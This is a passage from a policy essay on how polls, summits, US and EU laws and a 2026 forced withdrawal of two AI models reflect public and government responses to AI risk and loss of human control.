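The dates of individual stories give a rough minimum for how long attention lasted. Coxon was still on national television nine days after his post, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). By then OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which gave the programme a new reason to invite him. Ball's essay came out on 7 October, and the British prime minister gave a speech about losing control of AI on 30 November. The subject therefore stayed in public discussion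 for at least twelve weeks, but fresh news kept reviving it, and a slow loss of human influence might not produce news as often.

The surge doesn't seem to have changed people's overall view of AI much. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% said in March that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% said so at the end of September. The AP-NORC figure of 64% who thought AI was developing too fast is close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February. That comparison is less reliable because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it.

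### From Bletchley to Manchester

Governments' attention has also fallen and risen again, on a different schedule. The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about safety. The United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

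France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025 and gave it a much broader agenda. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. A year later, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi concentrated on development and wider access to the technology. The summits gave less priority to AI's dangers over these years, even as the technology became far more capable.

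Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Britain, present harms lost more attention than catastrophic risks did. Ministers said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech and would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research programme on alignment.

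Control of AI returned to the top of the British agenda in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

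The Compact would need support from the two countries that lead in AI. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi both spoke in favour of some limits, and the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has also resisted slowing AI down in case China gains an advantage, even though leaders of some American AI companies have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

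### Laws about incidents

Legislators have done much more about present harms than about catastrophic risk. In 2025, 38 American states adopted about 100 measures on AI, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most concerned issues such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. That May, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. In October, after the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, California required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about killing themselves.

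By the end of 2025, only California and New York had laws mainly about catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed after vetoing a stricter bill, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure rather than restrict what companies can build.

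SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than \$1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". This definition, like Ord's philosophical one, leaves out harm that accumulates. If AI systems caused a thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die, but no incident would meet the definition. A state government that could no longer function without AI would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 either, unless its dependence caused an incident of that size.

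The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess risks to society as a whole.

American politicians also disagree about which level of government should act. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a team to challenge such laws in court. In three 2025 surveys, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed letting Washington override the states. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, but respondents were divided over who should oversee it: 28% said the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24%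 Congress and 11% the president.

### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 the Trump administration intervened in the release of the most powerful models, which few people had expected it to do. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

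An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the administration's new framework for AI models works like a licensing system in practice. Its rules are largely secret. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so it is hard to know which dangers officials were looking for or whether they found any.

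The episode showed at least that a government could still make a leading AI company withdraw its best products. Like the insurer's week without its claims system, it also tested how people cope when a system they use is unavailable, though this test was accidental. Customers got through 19 days without the two models, but they could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's new ones, so the episode provides little evidence of how they would manage without AI.

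### What prompted each response

The table lists the main responses. "Trend" means that lawmakers or voters were reacting to a development that had built up over time, and "event" means that they were reacting to something specific that had happened.

| Response | What prompted it | Event or trend | Harm it addresses | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | ChatGPT's success and warnings from experts | Trend | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No |
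| EU AI Act, 2024 | Spread of AI into important decisions, then general-purpose models | Trend | Mainly present harms, plus large-scale risks from top models | Yes, in stages |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Fake and real sexual images of teenagers and others | Repeated events | Abuse of individuals | Yes |
| California's companion chatbot law, 2025 | Teenage suicides | Events | Harm to users, especially children | Yes |
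| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Growing abilities of top models | Trend | Large disasters from single incidents | Yes, mostly to disclose |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Growing abilities of top models | Trend | Dangerous new models | Not formally |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Two particular models | Event | National security | Yes, for 19 days |
| Data centre votes, November 2026 | Building projects and rising bills | Trend, felt locally | Costs, water and pollution | Yes, locally |
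| Proposed Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Prospect of AI that improves itself, after the September alarm | Both | Loss of human control | Not yet |

Some labels are debatable, since every event comes at the end of a trend. Even so, trends prompted more of these responses than we would expect if society waited for disasters before acting. Nobody had died in an AI catastrophe when California and New York passed their laws. But responses that required people to do more than disclose information usually dealt with a harm that somebody could photograph, find on a bill or attribute to a particular product.

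### Noticing, agreeing and being able to act

Since 2023, Americans at least have clearly noticed AI, although a society that notices a danger may still fail to agree about it, or agree and be unable to act. Half were more concerned than excited about AI before most had much experience with it. Barnett's 2023 objection to the assumption of "an inattentive humanity" has held up well.

Americans agree more on safety standards than on how much to slow AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. On a separate question about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. But people agree on a goal more easily than on who should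 pursue it, and the gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction could make future laws harder to pass.

Governments have used their power over AI more than Kulveit and colleagues might have expected. Towns have blocked buildings, states have imposed duties on some of the richest companies in the world, and the federal government took two models off the market. Rivalry has been the clearest obstacle to action, most obviously in Trump's worry about China.

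People have so far responded to powerful new models, deaths and buildings, which are all easier to notice than an insurer's shrinking claims department. Their responses therefore don't show how they would react to a slow loss of human influence. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to give up an effective AI system because too few people could do its job. The public wants to keep AI under human control, but no poll question mentioned what people would have to give up for that.

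The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act come closest to addressing the problem. For high-risk uses, a person must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. These uses include pricing life and health insurance, but not settling claims. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Even where the rules apply, they only guarantee that someone can switch the system off, which is of limited use if nobody is left who can do the work.
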